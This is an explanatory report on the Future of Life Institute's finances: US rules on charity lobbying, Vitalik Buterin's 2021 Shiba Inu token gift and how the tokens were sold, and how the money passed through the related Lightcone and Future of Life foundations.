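# The Future of Life Institute's Shiba Inu windfall and its AI policy advocacy

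## What was the Future of Life Institute before 2021, and what may a charity spend on politics?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in 2014 and ran it for years with volunteers. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital tokens that it recorded as worth $665.8 million, nearly 1,400 times its revenue the year before. FLI has since funded a great deal of work on AI risk. It lobbies in Brussels and Washington and campaigns publicly against the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. US tax law let it spend almost any amount on research, education and grants, but very little on lobbying.

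### A volunteer group with a famous donor

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. An early version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists the other two founders, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, as graduate students at Harvard and Boston University. Chita-Tegmark is married to Tegmark. FLI's *Our history* page dates the launch event at MIT to May 2014. The five founders still make up the whole board.

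Their stated aim was, and still is, to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. They were chiefly concerned with AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page. Through 2020, FLI reported paying no wages to officers or anyone else.

In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with economists, lawyers and ethicists, and soon afterwards Elon Musk pledged $10 million for a research programme. Galef (2015) announced the pledge in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. FLI set aside about $6 million of it for a first round, and nearly 300 applicants responded to the call for proposals. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that followed the selection closely, thought there were more good proposals than the budget could cover and added $1,186,000.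 Together the two donors funded 37 projects, on subjects such as how an AI system might learn what people want by watching them and how to keep weapons under meaningful human control. Open Philanthropy saw the round as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy also described what FLI was like to work with. Its staff admired how fast the group had organized a conference and a grants competition, but found the timetable compressed and the instructions to applicants unclear in places. They called the all-volunteer model "somewhat risky". FLI had no public relations professional for a programme that was bound to attract the press.

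FLI earned the rest of its early reputation through conferences, open letters and short films, which cost little. In January 2017 it held a five-day meeting at Asilomar, California, that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for developing AI. California's legislature endorsed them the following year. In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small autonomous weapons, and showed it at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva. FLI says the film has been viewed more than 100 million times. A 2018 pledge against letting machines decide to kill people has gathered over 5,000 signatures.

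FLI was already trying to shape law before 2021. In 2017 it rallied 3,700 scientists behind the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. In June 2020 it published a letter, signed by just over 120 people, urging the European Commission to consider AI's possible future abilities when writing its rules and to stand firm against industry lobbying.

FLI's finances in these years appear in its Form 990s, the tax returns that US charities must publish each year. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page collects them:

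| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

FLI's revenue was $2 million to $3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, about $12.8 million in all, and then fell by four fifths in 2020. Musk's pledge may well account for most of the $12.8 million, since he required FLI to spread the first $6 million evenly over three years. The public copies of the tax returns omit donors' names, so we can't confirm this from them. At the end of 2020, FLI had enough money for about five more years at that year's rate of spending.

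### The limits on a charity's politics

FLI is a 501(c)(3) organization, a type of charity named after the section of the US tax code that exempts it from income tax. Donors can deduct what they give. In return for these tax benefits, a 501(c)(3) may not spend anything on election campaigns or otherwise take part in them. It may lobby, which in tax law means trying to influence legislation, but lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities.

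Congress never said how much lobbying is substantial. Lawyers at the firm Venable explain in Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026) that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, looks at each charity's circumstances. It has sometimes considered the share of spending that goes to lobbying and sometimes the share of activities. MultiState, a compliance firm, says the court cases are usually read to mean that lobbying under 5% is not substantial. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption. The IRS may then charge it 5% of its lobbying spending for that year, and charge another 5% to managers who agreed to the spending knowing that it would probably make the charity lose its exemption.

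In 1976 Congress gave charities a way out of the guesswork. Under section 501(h) a charity can file a one-page form and have the IRS judge its lobbying by dollars alone, on what tax lawyers call the expenditure test. Churches and private foundations can't use it, but FLI is neither. The allowance depends on how much the charity spends on its mission in a year, on a scale set out in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. For a charity that spends $17 million, the sum goes like this:

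| Slice of yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $15.5 million | 5% | $775,000 |
| **Total: $17 million** | | **$1,000,000** |

Congress capped the lobbying allowance at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that spends $1 million a year may put up to 17.5% of it into lobbying, but at $17 million the limit is just under 6%. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*, so its limit was about 2%.

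The cap makes a large gift much less useful for lobbying than its size suggests. If FLI had used this test in 2020, its limit would have been 20% of $468,809, or about $94,000. Its return for 2021, the year of Buterin's gift, lists a limit of $953,289. FLI's legal lobbying limit therefore rose about tenfold in a year, while its revenue rose more than a thousandfold.

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying allowance on grassroots lobbying, in which it tries to influence legislation through the public. It may spend the whole allowance on direct lobbying, in which it puts its case to legislators, their staff or other officials who help write legislation. The $17 million charity could therefore spend its full $1 million on meetings in Congress, but no more than $250,000 of it on asking voters to phone their senators.

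A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, so spending $1.4 million against a $1 million limit would cost it another $100,000. Its tax exemption is at risk only if it overspends heavily across four years. The four-year ceiling on FLI's return for 2024 is $5.88 million, one and a half times the sum of its yearly limits.

FLI has stayed far below all of these limits. It reported $401,201 of lobbying on its 2024 tax return, and its limit that year was the full $1 million, according to the lobbying schedule on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax data. Over 2021–2024 it used about 30% of what the test allowed.

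One reason is that the definition of lobbying is narrow. It covers attempts to influence legislation, which means action by Congress, a state legislature, a local council or a similar body, or a public vote such as a referendum. It generally doesn't cover urging a government agency to write a rule under an existing law, or giving advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing. Research can argue for a position without counting as lobbying, as long as the charity sets out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusion and doesn't distribute it only to people on one side.

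For a campaigning group, the line between education and lobbying matters most in advertising. Under the Treasury's regulations, a message to the public generally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and urges people to act. An advertisement warning that AI companies are building something dangerous is therefore education, and a charity can buy as many as it can afford. If the same advertisement also cites a bill and asks people to call a senator, its cost counts towards the $250,000 limit on grassroots lobbying. FLI spent $1.86 million on advertising in 2024 and reported all of its lobbying as direct, which is possible under these rules.

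The expenditure test also counts only money, so any lobbying by FLI's unpaid volunteers from 2014 to 2020 would not have counted toward the limit.

### What the public records show

There are three kinds of public record for tracing FLI's money into politics, and each is incomplete in a different way.

The Form 990 is the best guide to the finances. On it, a charity reports its income, spending and assets, what it pays its officers and its largest contractors, and which American organizations received its grants. It reports lobbying as a total, without listing bills or meetings. The charity's own assets don't include money held by a related organization (a separate legal entity with ties of control or common purpose) or in a donor-advised fund (an account that a sponsoring charity legally owns while the giver advises on its grants). The biggest gap is the identity of donors. Charities report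 large donors to the IRS, but the public generally can't see who they are (Congressional Research Service, 2010). In the public data from FLI's 2024 return, the word "restricted" replaces the donors' names.

Federal lobbying reports include some political activity that the tax return doesn't show. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an organization to register if an employee spends more than a fifth of their time on lobbying. The organization must then report who lobbied and on what every quarter, and its political contributions twice a year. The Act defines lobbying differently from the tax code. It includes contacts with senior executive officials about regulations, executive orders and nominations, which the tax definition mostly excludes. It excludes testimony to Congress, published articles, work in the states and appeals to the public.

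Comparing the dollar figures is harder still, because a charity may choose to report its spending under the tax definition instead. Two groups doing identical work can correctly file different numbers. The reports also round to the nearest $10,000. Compliance is decent but uneven. The Government Accountability Office audits a sample each year, and its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) found that 22% of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed relevant past federal jobs.

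The European Union's Transparency Register has the broadest scope, covering anything an organization does to influence EU policy or legislation. Its *Guidelines* expressly include open letters, opinion polls, research and communication campaigns. Registration is nominally voluntary, but in practice a group must register to meet a European commissioner. Each entry lists the laws the group is trying to influence, the number of people working on them, and its meetings with commissioners and other senior officials. The groups supply most of this information themselves, and the register's staff check its quality.

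Non-commercial groups like FLI must give their total budget and sources of funding in the EU Transparency Register. ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns for lobbying transparency, puts the threshold for disclosing a funder at 10% of the budget. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, an entry on another AI policy group, notes that such groups have not had to state what they spend on lobbying since September 2021. The public version of the US Form 990 gives a lobbying total but leaves out the donors.

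Combining the two doesn't quite close the gap, because the definitions differ so much. On its 2024 tax return, FLI reported $36,665 of lobbying and $1,573,199 of policy work in Europe. Much of the larger sum would probably count as trying to influence policy under the EU's definition.

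## How did Shiba Inu tokens become a gift of hundreds of millions of dollars?

Buterin got the tokens he gave to FLI from their creator, without asking for them. In August 2020, someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu (SHIB), a memecoin, meaning a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke or fad and whose price depends on attention. Ryoshi issued about one quadrillion tokens, put half on Uniswap, an automated exchange, for people to trade, and sent the other half to Buterin.

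This was marketing. Anyone can send tokens to a cryptocurrency wallet if they know its address, and Buterin's was public. A coin half owned by the co-founder of Ethereum looked more respectable than one owned by an anonymous stranger. Ryoshi argued in a mock white paper, the "woofpaper", that "Shiba will grow and survive" as long as Buterin didn't sell (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*). Buterin already had more than a billion dollars of ether, Ethereum's own currency, so he seemed unlikely to sell. SHIB's website described his tokens to buyers as "burned", or destroyed, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*. They had not been destroyed, and he could sell them at any time. The creators of at least two other dog-themed coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, also sent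 him half their tokens.

In the spring of 2021, SHIB gained nearly 900% in two weeks, and big exchanges such as Binance began to list it. Dogecoin, the original dog-themed memecoin, had risen quickly, helped by Elon Musk's tweets, and SHIB's promoters called their coin the "DOGE killer". SHIB peaked at $0.00003791 on 10 May, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). At that price, Buterin's half had a book value of about $19 billion, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the market price, whether or not anyone could sell them all at that price.

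### Getting at the tokens

Buterin wanted to sell before the bubble burst, but he couldn't easily get at the tokens. They were in a "cold" wallet, meaning he kept its private key, the secret number that authorizes transfers, offline. He had split the key into two numbers, which he had to add together to recover it. One was in Canada, and the pandemic had left him in Singapore. According to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...* (Malwa, 2026), he phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to go into his closet and read out a 78-digit number, then added it to another 78-digit number from a piece of paper in his backpack.

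The same wallet held about 325,000 ether, most of his fortune. Once he had used its key on a laptop, the wallet was no longer safe for that much money, so he had to move the ether too. He bought a new laptop and set up a new wallet that needs several people to approve a transfer. A bug or mistake could have lost him all his ether. Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story* reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2021 that he had spent a few days checking the new wallet and had audited some of its code himself.

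He started selling on Wednesday 12 May. On Uniswap he sold 660 billion SHIB, 140 billion Akita Inu and 43 billion Dogelon Mars. He also withdrew 13,291 ether from a Uniswap trading pool, which brought his total to 15,719 ether, worth about $63 million. By subtraction, the coins he sold fetched only about 2,400 ether, or roughly $10 million.

Most of the ether, about $53 million worth, went to GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the ones it finds most effective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, received 1,050 ether. The Methuselah Foundation, which works to extend human lifespans, received 1,000 ether, and a group that supports new charter cities received 500.

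Buterin then gave away tokens and left others to sell them. On the same day he sent 50.7 trillion SHIB, with a book value of just over $1 billion, and 500 ether to CryptoRelief. The Indian entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had started the fund a few weeks earlier, when Covid was killing more than 4,000 people a day in India.

SHIB's price fell 33% after the transfer, and the total value of all SHIB dropped by nearly $4 billion. Traders were mostly reacting to the prospect of sales. Buterin had sold less than 0.1% of all SHIB in existence, and CryptoRelief was still deciding what to do with its share. Some of the drop was probably part of a wider fall in crypto prices, since ether fell 10% over the same day.

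Four days later, on Sunday 16 May, Buterin destroyed most of the SHIB he had left. He sent 410,241,996,771,871 SHIB, with a book value of $6.7 billion, to an address that nobody can spend from. The NZ Herald took the token count from the public transaction record. In a note attached to another transaction, Buterin explained that holding the coins forever "was never an option", because he would eventually have to move them to a safer wallet and people would read meaning into any move. He also didn't want the power that came with owning so much of someone else's project.

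The note, which The Independent's *Shiba Inu coin* quotes at length, also contains the first hint of the gift to FLI. Buterin wrote that he was burning 90% of his remaining SHIB and would give the other 10% to a charity he hadn't yet chosen, one that also worked to prevent large-scale loss of life "but with a more long-term orientation".

### How many tokens did FLI receive?

FLI fits that description, and *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reports that FLI received its SHIB in May 2021. FLI and the press have given the size of the gift in dollars rather than tokens, so the number of tokens must be calculated. If 410.2 trillion was 90% of what Buterin had left, the remaining 10% was about 45.6 trillion.

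| What Buterin did with his SHIB | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for ether, 12 May | 0.7 trillion | 0.1% |
| Gave to CryptoRelief, 12 May | 50.7 trillion | 10% |
| Destroyed, 16 May | 410.2 trillion | 81% |
| Kept for a second charity, apparently FLI | 45.6 trillion | 9% |
| **Total** | **507.2 trillion** | **100%** |

FLI valued the gift at $665.8 million, which comes to $0.0000146 a token if there were 45.6 trillion tokens. SHIB was trading at about $0.000016 on 17 May, the day after the burn, so the valuation is consistent with a transfer soon after the burn at a slightly lower price. This isn't proof, because SHIB's price was moving so fast that a somewhat different number of tokens on another day could have had the same value.

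In his 2026 account, Buterin described giving half of his unsold SHIB to CryptoRelief and half to FLI. The tokens he gave away were split roughly that way, 53% to 47%, but his description leaves out the 410 trillion he destroyed.

### Who influenced Buterin?

Some members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, have wondered whether they prompted the donations. A post on the movement's forum, *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, describes what they did. Between 7 and 10 May, Greg Colbourn pointed out in a Facebook group that Buterin held a fortune in memecoins and suggested that someone ask him to cash out about a billion dollars for the movement's causes. Luke Cockerham advised against asking on Twitter, where other traders would see that a huge sale might be coming. Giego Caleiro wrote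 to Buterin's father, who replied noncommittally.

Buterin began selling within days, but Colbourn wasn't sure the group could claim credit. A participant in another thread, *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell*, recalled several people contacting Buterin directly or through others, but was also unsure how much it had mattered.

The timing makes it less likely that effective altruists played a decisive role. Buterin had to recover a key from another continent, build a new wallet and spend days checking it before he could sell anything on 12 May, so he may well have begun before anyone's message reached him. He had also given CryptoRelief nearly $400,000 of another cryptocurrency on 24 April, so he didn't need effective altruists to tell him about it. They are more likely to have influenced his gifts to GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the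 movement had long favoured, though he could have known of both for years.

Buterin told Fridman that he had noticed more and more people talking about the dog coins, realized that his were worth billions, and thought of the good the money could do.

Buterin explained why he chose FLI in a March 2026 post on X, which Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes. He said FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing the major existential risks, including those from biology, nuclear weapons and AI. The roadmap also covered work on peace and on helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls the gift "large and unconditional", so FLI was not bound to follow the plan. Buterin has since complained that it changed course.

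### Why book value is not cash

Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens, or between 1.5% and 4% of their $665.8 million book value. He thought the market lacked depth, meaning that selling so many tokens would sharply push down their price.

Uniswap uses pools of currency instead of human dealers. Each pool holds two currencies, and traders swap one for the other. Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $10 million of ether, so that a token costs $1. In a standard pool, the product of the two amounts must stay the same, apart from a small fee. When someone puts tokens in, the pool pays out just enough ether to keep the product constant, so each additional token sells for less than the one before.

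| Tokens sold at once | Book value | Cash received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 million | $0.91 million | $0.83 |
| 10 million | $10 million | $5 million | $0.25 |
| 90 million | $90 million | $9 million | $0.01 |

Someone's 90 million tokens may be worth $90 million on paper, but selling them all to the pool would bring in only $9 million and lower the price by 99%. Even selling a billion tokens couldn't bring in more than the $10 million of ether that the pool started with.

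On 12 May, Buterin gave 49 trillion of his Akita Inu coins to Gitcoin, which funds work on Ethereum. They had a book value of $443 million, but The Block estimated that they would fetch about $5 million on Uniswap.

He was just as doubtful about SHIB. DL News' *Vitalik’s $1bn crypto maze* quotes him as saying on a podcast in June 2021, "After you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it." Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, also thought the SHIB market was too thin to absorb CryptoRelief's 50 trillion tokens, and he advised the fund to sell slowly.

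The example leaves out that a real market for a popular coin has many exchanges and that new buyers keep arriving. If a seller sells a little and waits, buyers can absorb the sale and the price may recover before the next one. Unlike Akita Inu, SHIB had a large following by then. It was on some of the world's largest exchanges and had hundreds of thousands of holders, so buyers were ready to spend much more on it than Buterin assumed.

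### What FLI got for its tokens

FLI's tax return for 2021 gives the best public evidence of what the tokens fetched. A charity normally records a donated asset as income at its market value on the day it arrives. If it later sells the asset for less, it records the difference as a loss. So the $665.8 million appears in full under contributions, and the loss on selling appears separately. ProPublica lists these amounts:

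| FLI's revenue in 2021 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $670,530,459 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −$123,558,439 |
| Investment income | $2,559,652 |
| **Total revenue** | **$549,531,672** |

All but about $4.7 million of the contributions came from Buterin's gift. If FLI sold every token in 2021, and the whole loss came from those sales, it received about $542 million in cash, or 81% of the gift's booked value.

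Buterin's estimate is lower, at around $500 million, though he may have been rounding. FLI recorded another $90 million loss on asset sales in 2022, so it may also have sold some of the tokens later. If that loss came entirely from SHIB, the total falls to about $452 million. The published summary doesn't break the losses down by asset, so we can only say that FLI probably turned the tokens into between $450 million and $540 million. Even $450 million is 18 times the most that Buterin expected.

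How FLI sold the tokens, over what period and through whom is not public. It almost certainly had professional help, because it paid less than $200,000 in wages in 2021, and selling hundreds of millions of dollars of a memecoin without crashing its price takes specialist skill. Charities commonly use intermediaries to turn donated cryptocurrency into dollars for a small fee, as Other Internet's *Aping into Progress* describes, and they bear the risk that the price drops while they wait. FLI's loss shows that it bore some of that risk.

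CryptoRelief has disclosed much more about its sale. Evgeny Gaevoy, the chief executive of the British trading firm Wintermute, offered to sell the fund's SHIB at cost, partly to test the firm's trading algorithms. He thought he might recover half of the book value at best. Wintermute sold the tokens in batches on several exchanges and handed over $463,898,925 in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, or about 45% of the SHIB's earlier valuation of $1.02 billion. FLI kept a larger share, 68% to 81%, but CryptoRelief's tokens had arrived before most of the fall in price, so the price per token is a fairer comparison. Wintermute got about $0.0000092 per token and FLI about $0.000011, perhaps a fifth more, if Buterin's $500 million figure is right. CryptoRelief then struggled to spend the money under India's rules on foreign donations, and in January 2022 it agreed to return $100 million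 to Buterin for riskier Covid projects, according to CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022).

Together the two charities took nearly $1 billion out of the SHIB market, and that money came from people buying a joke currency in the hope that its price would rise. Some holders were furious. One wrote in CryptoRelief's online chat that people were watching their life savings melt. Eric Wall, a Swedish software engineer and cryptocurrency trader, told DL News that the donation had also given SHIB a legitimacy it didn't deserve, which led more people to throw money at it. But Buterin told Fridman that for every holder who complained to him, ten were happy that "a fun pyramid gambling thing" had ended up helping the public. He regretted not asking traders how to get more for the coins, but felt he'd had to act quickly.

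### When the size of the gift became known

Buterin's gift to CryptoRelief made headlines around the world within a day, but his gift to FLI went largely unnoticed for almost three years, although it raised about as much money. A June 2021 Stockhead article reported that he gave SHIB to CryptoRelief and burned the rest, without mentioning the 10% he had set aside. In mid-2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme that he was funding, but that was only about a twentieth of what the tokens probably sold for.

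The money appeared in official filings. The public copy of FLI's 2021 tax return listed $670.5 million of contributions without naming Buterin. In 2023 FLI named Buterin's gift in a filing to the EU Transparency Register and valued it at €603 million. That implies a rate of about $1.10 to the euro, which is closer to the 2023 exchange rate than to the May 2021 rate of about $1.20, so FLI probably converted the dollar value when it filed.

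Few people noticed the gift until March 2024, when Bordelon reported it in Politico, calling it "previously unreported". FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, gave him the figure of $665.8 million. By then FLI had about two dozen employees, and Bordelon described its funds as comparable to those of the Brookings Institution and the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation.

Buterin didn't respond to Bordelon's request for comment. He added the estimate of $500 million in cash in a March 2026 post. Malwa also counted CryptoRelief's half to get the "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in the headline.

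## Where did the money go, and how much is left?

FLI moved nearly all of Buterin's money out of its accounts in 2022. About half of what it paid out went to two new charities that FLI's directors run. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, now pays for almost everything FLI does. FLI had net assets of $4.3 million at the end of 2025, about five weeks' spending at that year's rate.

The figures below for 2021 to 2024 come mainly from the tax returns on ProPublica. The 2025 figures come from audited accounts that the Future of Life Institute filed with the German parliament's lobbying register.

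| Year | Revenue | Spending | Grants to organizations (part of spending) | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $549.5 million | $16.1 million | $13.4 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | −$85.6 million | $379.0 million | $372.7 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.7 million | $16.3 million | $9.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.3 million | $17.4 million | $7.3 million | $5.1 million |
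| 2025 | $45.4 million | $46.2 million | $26.7 million | $4.3 million |

Revenue was negative in 2022 because of FLI's $90.0 million loss on asset sales.

FLI still held the whole fortune at the end of 2021. Intellispect, another website that republishes tax data, lists $335.0 million of securities that weren't publicly traded, $78.0 million of cash and savings, and $123.9 million of unspecified "other assets". The last item may have been cryptocurrency, since the balance sheet had no separate line for it. If so, FLI hadn't yet sold all of Buterin's tokens, or had bought other coins. A year later it held only $28,400 of digital assets.

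### The fall in 2022

FLI's net assets fell by $525.5 million in 2022. Grants account for $372.7 million of the fall, and investment losses for most of the rest.

The Future of Life Institute's tax return shows a net loss of $464.7 million for the year, about $61 million less than the fall in its net assets. The difference is unrealized losses, meaning drops in the value of assets it hasn't sold. Form 990 leaves these out of revenue, but the institute's *Statements of Financial Position* include them in a total investment loss of $150.8 million. Subtracting the $90.0 million lost on sales leaves $60.8 million, which is within $10,000 of the difference.

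FLI had $61 million of unrealized losses, which is odd given that it finished the year with only $11.4 million of investments. It probably gave the assets away after they had lost value, without ever selling them. Lightcone's first tax return, on Siviq, supports this. It shows that Lightcone received $112.6 million in publicly traded securities, rather than cash, in 2022.

Falling markets cost FLI 28% of the money it had at the start of 2022, a bad year for both shares and cryptocurrencies. It spent only $6.3 million on its own programmes and administration.

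The grants went to these recipients:

| FLI's grants in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,025,000 |
| Three other named groups | $4,225,550 |
| Recipients missing from the public grant list | $180,871,303 |
| **Total** | **$372,709,520** |

Kindora, a grants database for fundraisers, wrongly dates the Lightcone grant to 2025. FLI spent only $46.2 million that year, and Lightcone's return for 2022 reports contributions of exactly $162,587,667, all from related organizations. Kindora has put all the grants from FLI's 2022 to 2024 returns under 2025.

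Some of the smaller grants can be dated too. FLI's 2024 return lists twelve American grants, worth $6.3 million in total. Grantable, a database similar to Kindora, shows how the number and total changed from the year before, which implies that FLI made four American grants in 2023, worth $8.9 million. Only one set of four among Kindora's remaining entries adds up to that amount, and it includes a second payment to Lightcone, of $6.5 million, so FLI was still funding Lightcone in 2023.

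### The missing $181 million

Nearly half of the money FLI granted in 2022 doesn't appear in Kindora's list. It most likely went to one or more donor-advised funds at other charities.

FLI had probably used a donor-advised fund before. In 2021 it gave $10 million, well over half of its spending that year, to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". The foundation is a large sponsor of such funds. Lightcone gave it another $10 million in 2022 and stated on its own return that the money was for a donor-advised fund.

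The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) offers another clue. It gives an "amount recommended" for each grant, and advisers to donor-advised funds recommend grants. The grants include $1 million to the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit in San Francisco, and $450,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. Neither is in Kindora's list of 2022 grants, which comes from FLI's tax return, although a charity must report the American organizations to which it gives more than $5,000. Someone else probably paid these two grants on FLI's advice.

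The $181 million is less likely to have gone to an ordinary grantee. That grantee would have become one of the richest organizations in the field, and the largest grant in FLI's annual report is $1.1 million. A foreign recipient is harder to rule out, since the public version of Form 990 doesn't name foreign grantees. Kindora may also have missed some lines of the return.

Lightcone gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation a further $10.75 million in 2023 and 2024. It would have had little reason to do so if FLI already had well over $100 million there, so the money may be with another sponsor.

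### The two foundations

FLI's directors created both foundations in 2022. The Lightcone Foundation, registered in Nevada, essentially just holds investments, and it had no employees in its first year. Tegmark was its president, Aguirre its secretary and Chita-Tegmark its treasurer, and each reported working one hour a week. Tallinn was the fourth director. Krakovna was the only one of FLI's five directors not on Lightcone's board.

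At the end of 2022 Lightcone had $147.7 million. It held $129.5 million of this in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in stakes in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and $100 in cash. It classed all its net assets as subject to donor restrictions. Buterin had given the money to FLI without conditions, so FLI presumably attached some when it passed the money on, but the return doesn't describe them.

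Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* page shows total assets of $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024. By then Lightcone had given away $46.0 million over two years and received $6.5 million more from FLI. Without investment gains or other gifts, it would have had about $108 million left. The other $66 million probably came mostly from rising markets. Lightcone's 2024 revenue, which includes gifts but not unrealized gains, was only $9.7 million, so gifts that year probably account for little of the difference.

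Lightcone gave $25.3 million, more than half of its $46.0 million in grants, to FLI. It gave $10.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and almost all of the rest to the Improve the News Foundation, which works on the quality of public information, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which shares costs with FLI.

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), by contrast, is meant to start organizations as well as fund them, since its stated purpose includes "developing and supporting institutions" that steer technology away from extreme risks. Its first return, also on Siviq, shows $25.0 million at the end of 2022 and no spending. Tegmark was its president until 30 October of that year, when Aguirre took over, and Tallinn and Chita-Tegmark also sat on the board. FLF planned to begin research and operations in 2023. It was active by 2025, when it owed FLI $959,308 for staff and other costs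 that FLI had paid on its behalf.

The Windfall Trust, a charity concerned with sharing the economic gains from AI, has looser ties to this group. FLI's 2025 accounts list it as one of seven other charities on whose boards Aguirre sits, but record no grants or debts between it and FLI. The estimate below leaves the trust out because a shared director doesn't show that FLF founded it or that Buterin's money paid for it. FLI did fund another charity on the list, paying $1.1 million in 2022 to launch Wise Ancestors, which works on conservation.

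### FLI's largest donor is its own creation

FLI's revenue rose from $4.7 million in 2023 to $45.4 million in 2025, but almost all of it was money from Buterin's donation returning to FLI rather than new fundraising.

| Year | Contributions to FLI | From Lightcone | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 |
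| **Total** | **$71,245,993** | **$70,497,838** | **$748,155** |

Lightcone gave 99% of the total. The 2025 accounts name it as the source of that year's $45.2 million. For the earlier years, its role has to be inferred by matching several documents. FLI's 2024 return, on Siviq, reports $21,050,000 from related organizations without naming one, and Kindora lists a grant of the same size from Lightcone. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 show that FLI received $4,250,000 in 2023 and $21,050,000 in 2024 in the form of investments, the exact amounts of Lightcone's two grants. FLI then sold investments as it needed cash.

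Some of what Lightcone returned was investment profit, and a small part could have come from other donors. But all the contributions it received in 2022 came from related organizations, and the largest was FLI's. In 2023, FLI sent Lightcone $6.5 million and Lightcone sent $4.25 million back.

FLI doesn't claim to have raised this money from the public. On its website, it reported $85,000 of income from individual and new donors in 2024 and said it had covered the difference between income and spending "out of our endowment", meaning money it keeps invested to pay for work over many years. The current Future of Life Institute page uses the more careful phrase "our funds functioning as an endowment". Asked on their tax returns whether they held an endowment, both FLI (2024) and Lightcone (2022) answered no. The term fits the group's money as a whole, but neither charity classified its own assets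 that way.

Transfers within the group also distort FLI's spending figures. The money FLI gave Lightcone counted as spending when it left, and whatever came back counted again when FLI used it. FLI's spending from 2021 to 2025 adds up to $475 million. Without the 2021–2023 payments to Lightcone, FLF and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the unidentified grants of 2022, the total is about $90 million, just over half of which FLI spent in 2025. The $90 million leaves out any grants that donor-advised funds made on FLI's advice, so the group has spent more than this on its mission.

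### What FLI spent in 2025

The same correction makes the recent growth in FLI's spending steeper than it appears in the first table. Excluding the payment to Lightcone, FLI spent about $9.8 million in 2023, $17.4 million in 2024 and $46.2 million in 2025.

| Type of spending | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | $7.26 million | $26.72 million | 58% |
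| Marketing and communications | $1.86 million | $5.79 million | 13% |
| Payroll | $3.56 million | $5.02 million | 11% |
| Legal and professional services | $2.03 million | $4.37 million | 9% |
| Contracts and awards | $1.19 million | $2.00 million | 4% |
| Travel and events | $0.85 million | $1.72 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $0.64 million | $0.57 million | 1% |
| **Total** | **$17.40 million** | **$46.19 million** | **100%** |

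Grants nearly quadrupled and accounted for two thirds of the increase in spending. Marketing and communications costs tripled, overtaking payroll, which grew by only 41%. FLI therefore expanded mainly by paying other organizations and buying publicity.

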